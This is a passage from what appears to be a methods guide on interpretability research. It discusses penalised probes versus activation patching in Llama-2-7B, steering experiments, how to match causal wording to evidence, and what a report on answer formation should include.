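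Suppose there are 8,000 examples and the target has a standard deviation of 1. One direction has a standard deviation of 2 and a real correlation of 0.5 with the target, so its covariance with the target is 1. Another has a standard deviation of 0.01 and no real relationship with the target, but chance typically gives it a covariance of about 0.00011. Without a penalty, the useful direction gets a weight of 0.25 and the useless one gets 1.1. With $\lambda = 10{,}000$, the weights fall to 0.19 and 0.00009.

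A probe dominated by directions along which activations barely vary is a poor guide for patching, because swapping the coordinate along those directions between two runs changes almost nothing.

Emneby and colleagues tested this in Llama-2-7B with prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19". They patched a direction at the last token of the name from one person's prompt into another's, then measured how far the model's predicted decade was from the source person's birth decade.

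| Direction | Probe's squared error on its training data | Squared error in decades after patching |
|---|---|---|
| Probe without a penalty | 0.07 | 13.7 |
| Probe with the best penalty for patching | 0.25 | 7.1 |
| Direction trained directly on patching results | 0.69 | 6.4 |

The model's error with no patch is 13.7. The penalised probe's direction was 26° from the direction trained on patching results, while the unpenalised probe's was 85° away, almost perpendicular.

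Held-out data would also have revealed the problem in this case, since the unpenalised probe's error rose to 0.38 on new people while the penalised probe's stayed at 0.28. But in a small transformer trained on an artificial task, the unpenalised probe predicted better even on held-out data, and patching along its direction still had almost no effect.

Emneby and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the penalty by its effect in patching. Researchers should choose it on one set of prompt pairs and report results on another, because the best of a dozen penalties will look better than it is on the pairs used to select it. The advice is less certain for most answer probes, because they are classifiers and the theory covers regressions on continuous quantities. The penalised probe only halved the error, so patching along its direction gave partial control at best.

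Steering along a carefully chosen direction can still fail to produce the intended answer. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) tested a direction that decodes whether a digit in an addition receives a carry. Steering along it favoured the answer with the altered carry no more than steering along three random perpendicular directions at the same strength. The paper concludes only that changing this direction at one token and one layer is not enough to control the answer, and that carry information may still be present and matter to the output.

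### Matching the wording to the evidence

Each kind of evidence supports a different claim. The wording gets stronger down the table, but a result in one row doesn't establish the claims above it. For example, patching an activation can change the model's answer even where no probe succeeds.

| Evidence | Wording it supports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A probe beats its baselines on new prompts | "X is decodable at layer L and position P" | The winning option is decodable after the last option |
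| The lens reading changes with the correct answer | "X is output-ready at layer L" | The correct letter is output-ready from layer 17 |
| A full-vector patch changes the answer | "The output depends on the activation at L and P, on these prompts" | On opinion prompts, the output depends on the last token from about layer 12 |
| The same patch has no effect on a control pair | "The output depends on what differs in the main pair and not in the control pair" | The early effect requires a stated opinion |
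| Restoring a few heads restores the answer | "These heads are enough to restore the answer" | Four heads remove most of Llama's agreement |
| Patching one direction beats random directions on new prompts | "The output depends on this direction at L and P" | The correctness direction after each option, if it passes the comparison with random directions |

Verbs such as "encodes" and "computes", and phrases such as "the mechanism", express stronger claims than any in the table. Joshi and colleagues classify them as claims about what would have happened otherwise or claims that only one explanation exists. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes activation patching as a way to make definitive causal claims, which is too strong unless the claims cover only the effect of that patch on the prompts tested.

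In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) propose that papers making causal claims also list their assumptions, test at least one and explain what would change if it failed. For the opinion study, one assumption is that the last token doesn't encode the winning option's position before layer 17. The text-swapped prompt would test this. If the assumption failed, the study could claim only that the opinion arrives before the model retrieves a letter, not before it retrieves an answer.

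A report on where an answer forms should include:

- the exact label, and how often the correct answer and the model's answer differ
- the source, destination and control prompts, with the number of questions removed at each stage of screening
- the token position, and whether layer numbers start at 0 or 1
- the baselines for each probe, and the data used to choose layers, penalties and heads
- results for every layer tested, with the candidates' total probability after each patch
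- a case where the intervention had to work, and whether it did
- the main assumption behind any causal claim, a test of it, and the weaker claim that would remain if it failed
- the models and prompt formats where the result did not hold
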